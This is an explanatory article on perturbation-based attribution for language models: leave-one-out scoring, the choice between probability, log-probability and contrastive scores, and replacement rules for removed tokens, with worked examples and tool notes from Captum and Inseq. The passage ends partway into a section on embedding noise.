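# Perturbation-based attribution for language models: removing or replacing context and measuring the change in output probability

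## Token probabilities and the question attribution asks

Perturbation-based attribution is a group of methods for estimating how much each part of a text influenced what a language model wrote next. A researcher removes or replaces one part of the text, runs the model again, and compares the probability of the original output before and after the change. A sharp fall suggests that the output depended on the altered part, but if the probability barely changes, the part mattered little, at least on its own. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such scores to check generated statements, cut useless material from a prompt, and find malicious text planted in it.

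The target is the token or run of tokens whose probability the attribution scores explain. The context is all the text before the target: the prompt, any documents inside it, and whatever the model has already written. A source is a unit of the context that receives a score, and it can be anything from a single token to a whole document.

### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the system draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is appended, the probabilities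 for the next word are different, with 0.77 for "the". Models that generate text this way, from left to right and with their own output as further input, are called autoregressive.

Language models assign probabilities to tokens, which are often smaller than words. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that using single letters as tokens makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires an enormous vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. Current systems therefore use common segments such as "ing" or "pre", keep frequent words whole, and include single characters so that any string can be represented. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". An attribution score for "usty" alone is not very informative,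 which is one reason to treat words or sentences as the sources.

For each entry in the vocabulary, the last step of the network produces a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising only the second logit to 2 lowers the first token's probability to about 0.47, although its own logit has not changed. A fall in the target token's probability can therefore mean that its logit fell or that another token's logit rose, and we cannot tell which from the probability alone.

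(The word "logit" has a second meaning in this literature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use it for the function log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches a probability between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. With more than two tokens in the vocabulary, that quantity differs from the network's raw score.)

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is zero for a certain event and negative for anything less likely. For the Krusty Krab question, Mindful Modeler reports that the most likely first token of the reply, "No", has a log-probability of about −1.018, or a probability of 36%. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, halving a probability always lowers its log-probability by 0.693, whether the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

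They also turn products into sums, which matters as soon as the target is longer than one token. By the chain rule of probability, a model's probability for a whole output y1 … yT after a prompt x is

p(y1, …, yT | x) = ∏_t p(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

Each factor is the probability of one output token given the prompt and all earlier output tokens. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The bridge opened in March" and the question "When did the bridge open?", and the model answers "In March." The numbers below are invented.

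| Token | Text before it | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | prompt | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| March | prompt + "In" | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| . | prompt + "In March" | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| Whole answer | prompt | 0.456 | −0.785 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.456, and the three log-probabilities add up to −0.785, the logarithm of 0.456. Someone who cares only about the month can use the middle row alone, treating "In" as context. Since no log-probability is above zero, adding a token cannot raise the total. Long answers therefore usually have lower totals than short ones, so the useful comparison is between the same target under two different contexts.

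Measuring the change in output probability requires access to token probabilities, which openly released models provide. Mindful Modeler notes that some commercial services, such as GPT-5 and Claude, return no log-probabilities, and that others return them only for the few most likely tokens.

### Embeddings and causal attention

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token inside the network. The model stores one embedding for each vocabulary entry and learns the values during training. In the designs that Phuong and Hutter describe, the network usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because without some signal of order it would treat the text as an unordered collection of tokens. An experimenter can change the input by editing the text or by overwriting a token's embedding, for instance with zeros.

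Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the network computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it may draw on. A softmax converts the match between the query and each key into a weight, and the result is the weighted sum of the value vectors. In a causal model, a mask sets the match for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. Each position therefore receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing after the target can influence it. This also means that a single run over a prompt and a finished answer yields the probability of every token in the answer, without generating it again token by token.

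### What led to the output, and what supports it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ask which parts of the context, if any, led a model to generate a particular statement. They formalize the answer as a function that takes a list of sources and returns one number for each, meant to express its importance to the response. The definition doesn't specify what "importance" means, and two quite different readings of it have been called attribution.

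Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named these two readings corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement, as a citation does. A source supports a statement if it contains the same words, a valid paraphrase, or something from which the statement logically follows. This doesn't depend on how the statement was produced, and Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would support the sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution looks for sources that caused the model to produce the statement, so the results depend on the model.

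Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results when a model misreads its source. Suppose a report in the prompt contains the sentence "Of the 240 patients who enrolled, 24 withdrew", and the model writes that the trial enrolled 24 patients. No sentence in the report supports that claim, so a corroborative search finds nothing. A contributive method should find the sentence about enrolment, because the model would have been unlikely to write "24" without it. That sentence is useful to anyone trying to correct the error, which is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument for studying contributive attribution. They also combine the two ideas: if the sources that led to a statement don't support it, the statement is less likely to be accurate.

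Worledge and colleagues restricted the term "contributive" to training data. Their counterfactual is a model that never saw the source in training, which, taken literally, requires retraining the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the term to the context, where the counterfactual is the same model run on a text that lacks the source. This takes far less computation.

Worledge and colleagues separate a source's effect on the loss, which measures how improbable the original output is, from its effect on the meaning of what the model would otherwise write. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" without some source, only the wording has changed. The source did not contribute under their meaning-based test, though the probability of the original wording might well have dropped without it. A score built on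 token probabilities, like the loss, reflects changes of wording as well as changes of substance.

There is more dispute about the opposite of the misreading case, where a passage fully supports the answer but the model can produce the same answer from its training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of software documentation that correctly states that a command works in version 1.x of the pandas library. If the fact is also in the model's weights, removing the passage barely changes the output, so the passage scores near zero. Trinh and colleagues count that as a failure, because a system that relied on the score might discard the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, consider it correct to attribute no sources when the model answered from prior knowledge.

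The disagreement is partly about what attribution should measure. Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether the text of a passage contributes from whether the knowledge it carries contributes, and perturbation tests only whether the text does. Even for the text, a near-zero score shows only that the passage was not necessary for the output. The model may still have drawn on the passage when it was present.

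### From grey squares to generated text

Methods for the contributive question fall into three families. Perturbation methods change the input and measure the change in the output. Gradient methods use the derivatives of the output with respect to each embedding, which measure how sensitive the output is to very small changes in that embedding. Attention methods treat the attention weights on each earlier position as a sign of its importance.

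Perturbation predates the current generation of language models. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the most likely label became "tennis ball". For most other positions, the label stayed "pomeranian".

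In a second photograph, of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Occlusion measures influence on the output, which can differ from how strongly a feature is active inside the network. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly classifies occlusion as a method that treats the network as a black box. It also describes an early variation from 2014, in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels, so researchers were already varying what they used to cover part of the image.

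Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the idea to text. They erased words, single dimensions of word vectors, or hidden units, and measured the effect on the log-likelihood of the correct label. Write S for the negative log-probability of the correct label with everything in place, and S′ for the same quantity after the erasure. Their importance score is the relative change, averaged over examples:

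I = (S′ − S) / S

(The formula as printed has S − S′ on top, which could never exceed 1. The scores in their tables, which run as high as 104, fit only the order given here.)

Dividing by S makes the score much larger when the correct label's probability starts near 1. If erasing a word lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is above 100. If the probability falls by the same factor from 0.60, to about 0.21, the score is roughly 2. The plain difference in log-probability is 1.04 in both cases, which makes it easier to compare across examples.

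On film reviews, the method singled out words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful". The negative scores were more informative, because they marked words whose removal improved the classifier's prediction. For example, removing "bonehead" from the very positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction. Li and colleagues used such cases to diagnose errors, and found that the classifier made mistakes when a positive or negative word appeared in an ironic or concessive sentence, or merely described the plot.

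They also ran an experiment that limits what we can conclude from any erasure score. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, another dimension took its place, and deleting both before retraining did not hurt performance. The scores were correct about what one trained network relied on, but they did not show that the task required it.

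These early experiments concerned classifiers and taggers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and can be measured against a correct answer. Text generation is similar up to a point. Mindful Modeler describes a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5. One difference is that the target is now whatever the model wrote, so a positive score means only that a source made that output more likely, whether or not it is true.

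The other difference is that an answer is a chain of predictions. An eight-token question with a six-token reply gives 48 pairs of input and output tokens to score, not counting the influence of the reply's earlier tokens on its later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) identifies adapting single-step methods to such chains as the central difficulty, because the prompt influences later tokens partly through the text the model has already written.

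The usual procedure keeps the original answer fixed. To score a phrase in the middle of a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of that phrase given the context, the question and the response so far, then recompute it with the context altered. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the sampling method matters only when the model first generates its response. During scoring, the software feeds the original tokens back in one at a time and records the log-probability of each.

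## Removing one source and scoring the output again

Leave-one-out attribution removes one source at a time and scores the output again. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) call this perhaps the easiest definition of importance to interpret, and they judge faster methods by how closely their scores match leave-one-out scores.

1. Run the model on the full context and keep what it writes.
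2. Choose the target, which may be the whole answer or a few tokens of it, and fix its tokens.
3. Split the context into n sources.
4. Feed the full context and the target to the model, and add up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens.
5. Delete one source, feed in the shortened context with the same target, and add up the log-probabilities again.
6. Subtract the new total from the total in step 4. The difference is the score of the deleted source.
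7. Put the source back, and repeat steps 5 and 6 for each of the others.

For a target y, a context C and a source s_i, the leave-one-out score is

LOO(i) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without s_i)

If the target starts partway through an answer, C includes the earlier part of that answer.

The method runs the model once on the full context and once with each of the n sources removed, for a total of n + 1 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as n runs for a prompt of n tokens, which is equivalent if the full-context score is already available.

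### Why the original output stays fixed

Re-scoring keeps the original answer fixed and measures how its probability changes when a sentence is deleted. This avoids two problems with having the model answer again. First, a model usually samples its words at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ even when nothing is missing. Second, if the answer goes from "In March" to "It opened that spring", someone has to decide how large a change that is.

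Generating new answers is also a poor way to detect small effects. If removing a source lowers the probability of an answer from 0.80 to 0.75, a researcher would need roughly 550 answers from each version of the context to detect the difference at about two standard errors. Re-scoring the same answer with and without the source gives both probabilities in two runs.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) adds that generating a new answer without the source addresses a different question, which is what the model would write in that case. Re-scoring the target answer does not settle this. If the target's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.05, 0.75 of the probability has moved to other continuations, but the score does not show which ones.

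### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences about a museum and asks which day the museum is closed. The model answers "Monday" with probability 0.80, and we can treat that answer as a single token. The numbers here are invented.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "Monday" | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | | |
| "The museum closes on Mondays." | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
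| "Staff clean the empty galleries at the start of each week." | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| "The café closes on Tuesdays." | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The last column gives the leave-one-out scores. A score of 2.77 means the answer was 16 times as likely with the first sentence as without it, and a score of 0.29 corresponds to a factor of 1.33.

The sentences rank in the same order in both columns, but their relative sizes differ. The first sentence is not quite four times as important as the second by probability, and almost ten times as important by log-probability. The log scale also has no upper limit. If removing the first sentence had lowered the probability to 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the drop in probability would have risen only from 0.75 to just under 0.80, but the leave-one-out score would have risen from 2.77 to 7.38.

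Neither column gives each source's share of the answer. The three drops in probability add up to 0.87, but the probability could fall by at most 0.80.

### Negative scores

The sentence about the café has a negative score because removing it makes "Monday" more likely. It mentions another closing day, so it gives some support to the wrong answer.

Negative scores turn up in practice too. With the software library Captum, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, tested a prompt that asked whether an enthusiastic film review was positive or negative. The prompt included four labelled reviews as examples, and all four turned out to make the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. The one example that carried the label "Positive" had the lowest score of all, at −0.28. (These were Shapley values, which average a source's effect over all the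 orders in which the sources could be added, so they are not leave-one-out scores in the strict sense.)

Repetition can have a similar effect. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), four models read a prompt containing 30 repetitions. Cutting the repetitions to the number that worked best for each model raised the target's probability in all four, by between 0.016 and 0.141. Choosing the best number for each model makes some gain likely, though the confidence intervals all excluded zero.

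Some methods discard negative scores. Trinh and colleagues set them to zero, then divide each remaining score by the total to get its share. A source whose share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of sources, counts as support from the context, and the method assigns the rest to the model's own knowledge. In the museum example, the shares are 91%, 9% and 0%. The cleaning sentence has a share of 9%, well below the threshold of one third, so the method doesn't count it as support, even though removing it lowered the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.60.

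*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also sets negative scores to zero. Its method multiplies scores along chains of tokens, and negative values would make the products switch sign and cancel one another. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a stable calculation, but it would make the café sentence look irrelevant.

### Which number to read

The log-probability is only one of the numbers that a researcher can compare before and after a removal. For a single target token and single removals, some of the alternatives can't change the ranking. Write p for the target's probability with the full context and p_i for its probability without source i. Scores based on probability, log-probability and log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), all have the form

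g(p) − g(p_i)

where g is a function that rises with p. The first term is the same for every source. The order therefore depends only on p_i, and the source whose removal leaves the lowest probability always comes first.

The raw logit does not fit this pattern, because the target's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a target with logit 3 has probability 0.88 when the other token has logit 1. Removing source A lowers these logits to 2 and −1, so the target's probability rises to 0.95 even though its logit falls by 1. Removing source B instead leaves the target's logit at 3 and raises the other token's to 3, so the target's probability falls to 0.50. Ranking the sources by the drop in the target's logit therefore puts A above B, while using the drop in probability reverses the order.

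Probability and log-probability can also disagree once a score combines several numbers. Suppose that a target has two tokens, with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10. Removing source A lowers the first to 0.40, and removing source B lowers the second to 0.01. If we add up the drops in probability, A scores 0.50 and B only 0.09. If we add up the drops in log-probability, A scores 0.81 and B scores 2.30. (The probability of the two tokens together agrees with the log-probabilities, as it must, since it is their product: it falls from 0.09 to 0.04 without A and to 0.009 without B.)

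Averages over many removals raise the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of removing each source twice, once with the rest of the context intact and once with a third source also removed. Removing A lowers the target's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 in the intact context and leaves it at 0.02 when the third source is gone. Removing B lowers it from 0.80 to 0.70 in the intact context and from 0.02 to 0.002 when the third source is gone. The average drop in probability is 0.20 for A and about 0.06 for B, but the average drop in log-probability is 0.35 for A and 1.22 for B. The two measures rank the sources differently because B's drop from 0.02 to 0.002 is tiny in probability but large in log-probability.

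Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until their user has settled five things, which together make up an "attribution contract":

- the score read from the model, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed during the test
- the output to explain
- the process that generates the output
- the features that may receive credit

In the museum example, the model generates the output "Monday" from left to right, and the score is the log-probability of that output. The question stays fixed, and the three sentences may receive credit.

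Nguyen tested how much the choice of score matters by changing only the score and comparing the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The test used OLMoE, an openly released model, and 120 questions from a public dataset. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

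The last figure doesn't contradict the argument above that probability and log-probability have to agree, because Nguyen computed all the scores with Integrated Gradients instead of deleting anything. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. At each point on the path, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. Because the probability changes along the path, the two sums weight parts of the path differently and can rank the tokens in a different order. The experiment shows that the choice of score matters a great deal for Integrated Gradients, but its figures don't apply to leave-one-out scores.

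#### Scoring the whole distribution

All these scores concern the target alone. A removal can also rearrange the other possible outputs, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence captures this by comparing the next-token distributions before and after:

KL = Σ_j p(j) log( p(j) / p′(j) )

Here p(j) is the probability of token j with the full context and p′(j) is its probability after the removal. If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the leave-one-out score for the first token is zero, but the divergence is 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a source raised or lowered the target's probability.

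*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses both kinds of measurement to detect unsupported statements. For each chunk of the context, it averages the drop in log-probability and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, over the answer's tokens. It then records the largest value, the mean over all chunks, and the mean of the top two, because a claim can rest on several passages.

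#### Comparing the target with a rival

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a score for one token mixes too many decisions together. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Common attribution methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore compare the target with a rival, which they call the foil, and subtract the foil's change from the target's:

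S(i) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

Here q is the model's output for a token and x is the input. Removing "from" lowers q for "barking" and "crying" by similar amounts, so most of its effect cancels. The method attributes the choice of "barking" to "dog" when the foil is "crying", and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

The contrast also removes the conflict between logits and log-probabilities. Both tokens share a softmax denominator, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the two-token example above, source A now scores −1 and source B scores 2 with either measure.

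Yin and Neubig tested the idea on ten graduate students, who guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The gain in accuracy was small, but the students called the contrastive explanations useful 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones. When GPT-2 had preferred the correct word, they did slightly worse with the contrastive version (77% against 79%).

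More recent evidence favours contrasts. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines how to tell whether a claim came from the supplied documents or from the model's memory. Leave-one-out scores reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A contrast between tokens did much better. One reason is that removing a passage takes support away from all the candidate answers at once, without forcing a choice between them. However, someone has to choose the foil for a contrast, and the scores explain only that comparison.

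### Choosing the size of a source

A context of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences takes 1,001 runs if the sources are tokens and 51 if they are sentences. Larger sources are also easier to interpret than fragments such as "usty", and deleting a fragment can distort the text. The prompt in Captum's tutorial mentions the city of Palm Coast, and the tokenizer splits "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m". Deleting either piece leaves the name of a city that doesn't exist, so the change in the output may reflect the odd spelling more than the city's influence.

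Smaller sources give more detail. A high score for the sentence "The museum closes on Mondays" shows where the answer came from, and scores for its words could show that "Mondays" mattered and "on" did not. But the words' scores may not add up to the sentence's score, because a sentence often still makes sense with one word missing.

The sums work better for larger units. Liu and colleagues removed whole paragraphs from question-answering prompts and found a correlation of 0.97 between each paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. A few paragraphs with very large scores could account for much of that correlation, since only a few sources usually matter in such tasks. The result is still good evidence that a low-scoring paragraph rarely contains an important sentence, at least in that kind of prompt.

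*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the records of AI agents, and treats the components of a record, rather than units of grammar, as the sources. It divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the target, which makes scores for short and long targets easier to compare without changing the order of the sources.

### Varying how far back the model can read

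Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, shorten the context instead of removing one piece from it. They give the model only the last token before the target, then the last two, and so on up to 1,023. At each length, they calculate the KL divergence between the prediction from the longest context and the prediction from the shorter one. A token's importance is the amount by which the divergence falls when that token enters the context:

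Δ(m) = D(text after m) − D(m and the text after it)

Here D is the divergence and m is the token. The score is negative if adding the token moves the prediction further from the one based on the longest context. In one passage, an owl swoops through a dining-room window, and a character turns out to be afraid of birds. The prediction for "birds" changed most when words such as "owl" and "swoop" entered the context.

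The results can differ from those of leave-one-out, which keeps the text on both sides of the missing token. This method omits everything before token m from both measurements, so a high score means that m adds something the later text lacks. If a name occurs twice, the nearer mention is added first and gets most of the credit. Under leave-one-out, both mentions may score low because each can make up for the loss of the other.

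A single run covers every position in a text, so N runs are enough for every target and every context length in a document of N tokens. The model must accept text that starts in the middle of a document. Cífka and Liutkus consider this a safe assumption for many large models, because developers usually train them on chunks that begin at arbitrary points.

#### How much context matters

Researchers had shortened contexts before, mainly to find out how much text models use. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) found that an LSTM, a type of network that came before today's transformers, used about 200 tokens of context on average, and that word order mattered only within the most recent 50. Cífka and Liutkus found that GPT-2 and GPT-J gained most of their accuracy from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were an exception because they kept getting easier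 to predict as the context grew. They were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but beyond 162 tokens they were easier than common nouns.

Newer models show a similar preference for nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model could still predict the next token correctly and confidently. For 75–80% of the sequences in their long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough. However, they included only tokens that the model already predicted correctly and confidently, which probably favours easy ones. The model needed more text under a stricter test, which required the whole next-token distribution to stay close to the one from the full context.

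Averages over all tokens suggest that context affects predictions over longer distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that predictions of web text kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or somewhat over 2,000 tokens. For poetry, the improvement seemed to level off. Their curves compare different tokens at different context lengths, so they describe a body of text and can't be used to attribute any single output.

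Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, comes closer to attribution by keeping the target fixed while the context grows. To isolate the effect of word order, he subtracted the benefit that the same words gave when scrambled. The remaining benefit fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance and was still positive at nearly 1,000 tokens, far beyond the 50 that Khandelwal and colleagues reported for their LSTM. At that rate, the tokens from 100 to 1,000 back contribute about as much in total as those from 10 to 100 back.

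That equality depends partly on the choice of score. Barenholtz measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, and found an exponent of 1.04. In log-probability units the exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold stretch contributes about a third less than the one before it.

These averages don't show how much context a particular task needs. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of questions about long documents, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 16.0 to 24.2 as the context grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shows that length itself may have little to do with such results. On one task, Claude Opus answered at least 95% of questions correctly with the full context. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered this to 30%, but making the same cut by removing only distracting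 material kept it at 95%. Both studies measured correct answers rather than the probability of a fixed target, but in context length probing too, a sudden change at some distance may only mean that the relevant sentence was there.

### The procedure in Captum

Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, implements the leave-one-out procedure as FeatureAblation. To apply it to generated text, the user wraps it in LLMAttribution, which handles the target and its probabilities.

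The user then defines the sources, which can be individual tokens or slots in a template. In the tutorial's prompt, "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", the slots hold the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. The user can group related slots, such as the city and state, so that Captum removes them as one source.

According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the user can supply a target output or let the model generate one. By default, the model generates up to 25 tokens without random sampling. The score is the log-probability of the target unless the user asks for the probability. Miglani and colleagues also allow custom scores, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is. Captum normally feeds in the target one token at a time. It can also score the whole target in a single pass, which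 is faster but may give slightly different logits.

The result consists of one score per source for the whole target and a grid with a score for each pair of source and target token. The grid can show effects that cancel out in the total. Miglani and colleagues give Shapley values for the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city, "Palm Coast", scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These sum to −0.07, so a single score for the three activities would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

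These values compare Palm Coast with other cities, not with a gap in the sentence. By default, a Captum template deletes a missing source by replacing it with an empty string. But without "Dave", the prompt begins "lives in Palm Coast" and has no subject. Captum therefore lets the user supply a substitute such as "Sarah", and the score then measures the effect of writing "Dave" instead of "Sarah".

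## What to put in place of a removed word

A replacement rule, such as substituting "Sarah" for "Dave", determines which altered text is compared with the original to calculate a score. In the example prompt "Paul adopted a puppy. When the doorbell rings, it starts to", which a model continues with "bark", the source is "puppy" and the target is "bark".

| Replacement rule | What the model receives |
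|---|---|
| Deletion | "Paul adopted a. When the doorbell rings, it starts to" |
| Filler token | The original prompt with a special token in place of "puppy" |
| Zero embedding | The original prompt with a vector of zeros in place of the embedding of "puppy" |
| Blocked attention | The original prompt, but no other position can read from "puppy" |
| Noise | The original prompt with a small random change to the embedding of "puppy" |
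| Random word | "Paul adopted a seldom. When the doorbell rings, it starts to" |
| Plausible word | "Paul adopted a kitten. When the doorbell rings, it starts to" |
| Average over words | One version of the prompt for every word that could fill the gap |

### Deletion

Deletion removes the source and closes the gap, so the score measures how much less likely the target is after the shorter text. Deletion can also change the text in other ways. For example, deleting a 20-token sentence moves everything after it 20 positions closer to everything before it.

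The tokens around the gap can also change. Suppose a researcher deletes the hyphen from "re-sign the contract". If the software removes it from the text and tokenizes again, "re" and "sign" may merge into "resign", which means nearly the opposite. If the software instead removes the hyphen from the list of tokens, "re" and "sign" stay separate, and the model receives a split that the tokenizer might never produce from ordinary text.

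Deleting a single word often breaks the grammar. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of "It's a masterpiece", which becomes "It's a". If a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from a positive review will change its prediction, and deleting words from a negative review will change very little, whatever the words mean. Deleting whole sentences or paragraphs is less of a problem because the remaining text usually still reads normally.

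### Filler tokens and zero embeddings

Replacing a word with a filler token keeps the prompt at its original length, so no other token moves. Common choices are the padding token, which software uses to bring texts to equal length, and the token that stands for unknown words. Some models, such as BERT, also have a mask token, which marks the gaps they learn to fill during training. The score measures the effect of having the original word instead of the filler, so it also depends on any effect the filler itself has on the output.

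*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun". A classifier gave the review a 0.979 probability of being positive, and replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890. The log-probability drops by only 0.095, but Kim and colleagues measure importance by the change in base-2 log-odds, which is about 2.5. They also tested the unknown-word token, but left out the mask token because the classifiers' training data did not contain it.

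Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, so researchers sometimes use the end-of-text token. This is risky because the token separates unrelated documents in training, so a model can learn that the text before it helps little in predicting the text after it. Replacing "puppy" with this token may also weaken the influence of "Paul adopted a", and the score for "puppy" would include that loss.

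The choice of filler can be a software default that the user never sees. Inseq, an open-source library for explaining text generation, uses Captum for its occlusion method. A maintainer explained on GitHub that Inseq replaced sources with the unknown-word token by default and did not yet let users change it. GPT-2's standard tokenizer uses its end-of-text token for unknown words, so this default can put a document boundary in the middle of a prompt.

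Inseq's code also takes the absolute value of each occlusion score. The café sentence in the museum example, which scored −0.10, would get 0.10 and appear to support the answer.

A zero embedding replaces the word's vector with zeros but keeps its position in the input. This differs from the "zero erasure" of Kim and colleagues, which replaces the word with the padding token, number zero in the vocabulary. With a zero embedding, the score measures how much the output depends on the word's vector, compared with a vector of zeros. Harbecke and Alt object that no text produces a vector of zeros, so the model's response to it may have nothing to do with how the model handles language.

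### Blocking attention to the source

A researcher who has access to the network's internals can leave the text alone and prevent other positions from reading the source. Liaw and colleagues give a formula for doing this by degrees. Each context token i has a weight w_i, which runs from 0 when the token is fully present to 1 when it is fully absent. Each position j then has a survival factor χ_j, which equals 1 − w_i if the position holds context token i, and 1 otherwise. The output of an attention head at position t is

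o_t(w) = Σ_j M_tj χ_j(w) exp(a_tj(w)) u_j(w) / Σ_j M_tj χ_j(w) exp(a_tj(w))

Here a_tj is the match between the query at position t and the key at position j, and u_j is the value vector at position j. M_tj is the causal mask, which is 1 if position t may read position j and 0 otherwise. When all the weights w_i are zero, the formula is ordinary attention.

Suppose that position t can read three positions, and that the exponentials of their matches are 6, 3 and 1. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the first position holds the source and w_i is 0.5, its exponential counts as 3 instead of 6, and the attention weights become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. If w_i is 1, they become 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

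The formula applies to every head in every layer. Blocking attention only in the last layer wouldn't be enough, because later positions would already contain information about "puppy" from earlier layers.

All the other operations in a transformer work on each position separately, so with w_i at 1, the remaining positions go through exactly the same states as if the token had been deleted and they had kept their old position numbers. This doesn't fix the grammar, since the rest of the network still processes "Paul adopted a" followed by a full stop. At least one position outside the context, such as a start-of-text token, must stay readable, or the denominator could be zero.

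Leave-one-out scores need only weights of 0 and 1. Liaw and colleagues use the values in between because their faster estimation method relies on derivatives with respect to the weights.

Inseq includes a related technique, value zeroing, which sets the source's value vector to zero but leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the example above, the first position would keep 60% of the attention but contribute nothing, whereas blocking attention redistributes that 60% to the other positions. Value zeroing measures the resulting change in the network's hidden states, not in the target's probability.

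### Adding noise to the embedding

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, change each embedding slightly instead of removing it. Their aim is to keep the altered input close to what the model handles normally. The method has four steps:

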